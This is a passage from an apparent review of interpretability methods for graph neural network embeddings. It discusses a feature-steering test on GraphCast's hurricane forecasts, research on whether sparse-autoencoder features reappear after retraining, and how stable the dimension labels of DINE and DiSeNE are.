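With more features than dimensions, the features' directions can't all be at right angles, so pairs of different features also contribute to the score. If each node has 32 active features, a sum of 512 terms, one per dimension, becomes a sum of up to 1,024 terms, one per pair of features. Two drugs could get a high score without sharing any features. DINE and DiSeNE avoid this because they calculate the score directly from their new coordinates, with one term per coordinate.

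### Changing a feature to test its label

A feature that is active in hurricanes might only detect rotating air at certain latitudes. MacMillan and Ouellette therefore changed the cyclone feature inside GraphCast and observed how the forecast changed. At each step, they multiplied the feature's strength by $1+\gamma$, rebuilt the node vectors, and added back what the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that nothing else changed.

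They did this for Hurricane Ida, starting on 28 August 2021 as the storm was intensifying, and ran the forecast for ten days. With $\gamma$ between −0.5 and 0.5, higher values always produced stronger winds and lower central pressure. The storm kept roughly its original path and weakened after reaching land. Only the largest increase led to an unrealistic storm. For moderate changes, wind and pressure remained in the balance that physics requires around a hurricane, even though the intervention changed only one feature. The other cyclones they tried responded similarly.

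This is much better evidence for a label than a match with a map, because it shows that the feature affects what the model predicts about hurricanes. MacMillan and Ouellette leave open whether the physical balance comes from the feature itself or from later layers that correct an unusual input. They don't report the same experiment with an unrelated feature that is also active in the storm, which would show how specific the effect is.

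A similar test would be easy for DINE and DiSeNE. If we raise one coordinate of a node, its score with every other node $v$ rises in proportion to $h_d(v)$. If the dimension is labeled as a certain community, the nodes whose scores rise most should belong to that community. The test would also cover pairs with no recorded edge, which explanation subgraphs leave out.

### Do the labels survive retraining?

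A label is of little use if researchers have to work it out again after every training run. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared autoencoders trained on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. For one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the strongest features, as MacMillan and Ouellette's does, were less stable than those that use a penalty to keep features sparse. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the model's activity but shouldn't be treated as a complete list of what it uses.

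The unstable features may matter less than you would expect from their number. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the vectors and preserve the model's predictions, while each unstable one had little effect. In an artificial example, different runs found the same low-dimensional subspace but divided it into different features, so the unstable features weren't just noise. This resembles the problem of turning the axes, confined to a small part of the space. In such cases, a lasting label can apply to the subspace but not to any single feature in it.

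These results come from much larger autoencoders than those trained on GNNs, so the 30% figure may not apply to GraphCast. The cyclone feature could well be among the stable ones, given its large effect on forecasts, but checking this would require training the autoencoder again.

In DINE and DiSeNE, a dimension's index can change between runs without harm because the label is attached to the subgraph, so a user can recognise the same community under a new index. DiSeNE's plausibility on the ring of cliques varied by only 0.002 over five runs. Since the cliques were fixed, the important dimensions must have matched the same cliques nearly every time.

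The evidence from real graphs is weaker. DiSeNE's average match on Cora varied by 0.003, but an average can stay the same while the individual dimensions match different communities. In one of DINE's settings on PubMed, even the average sparsity score had a standard deviation of 0.242 around a mean of 0.684. A direct test would be to train the embedding twice, pair each dimension from one run with the dimension from the other whose subgraph overlaps its own the most, and count how many pairs would get the same label.
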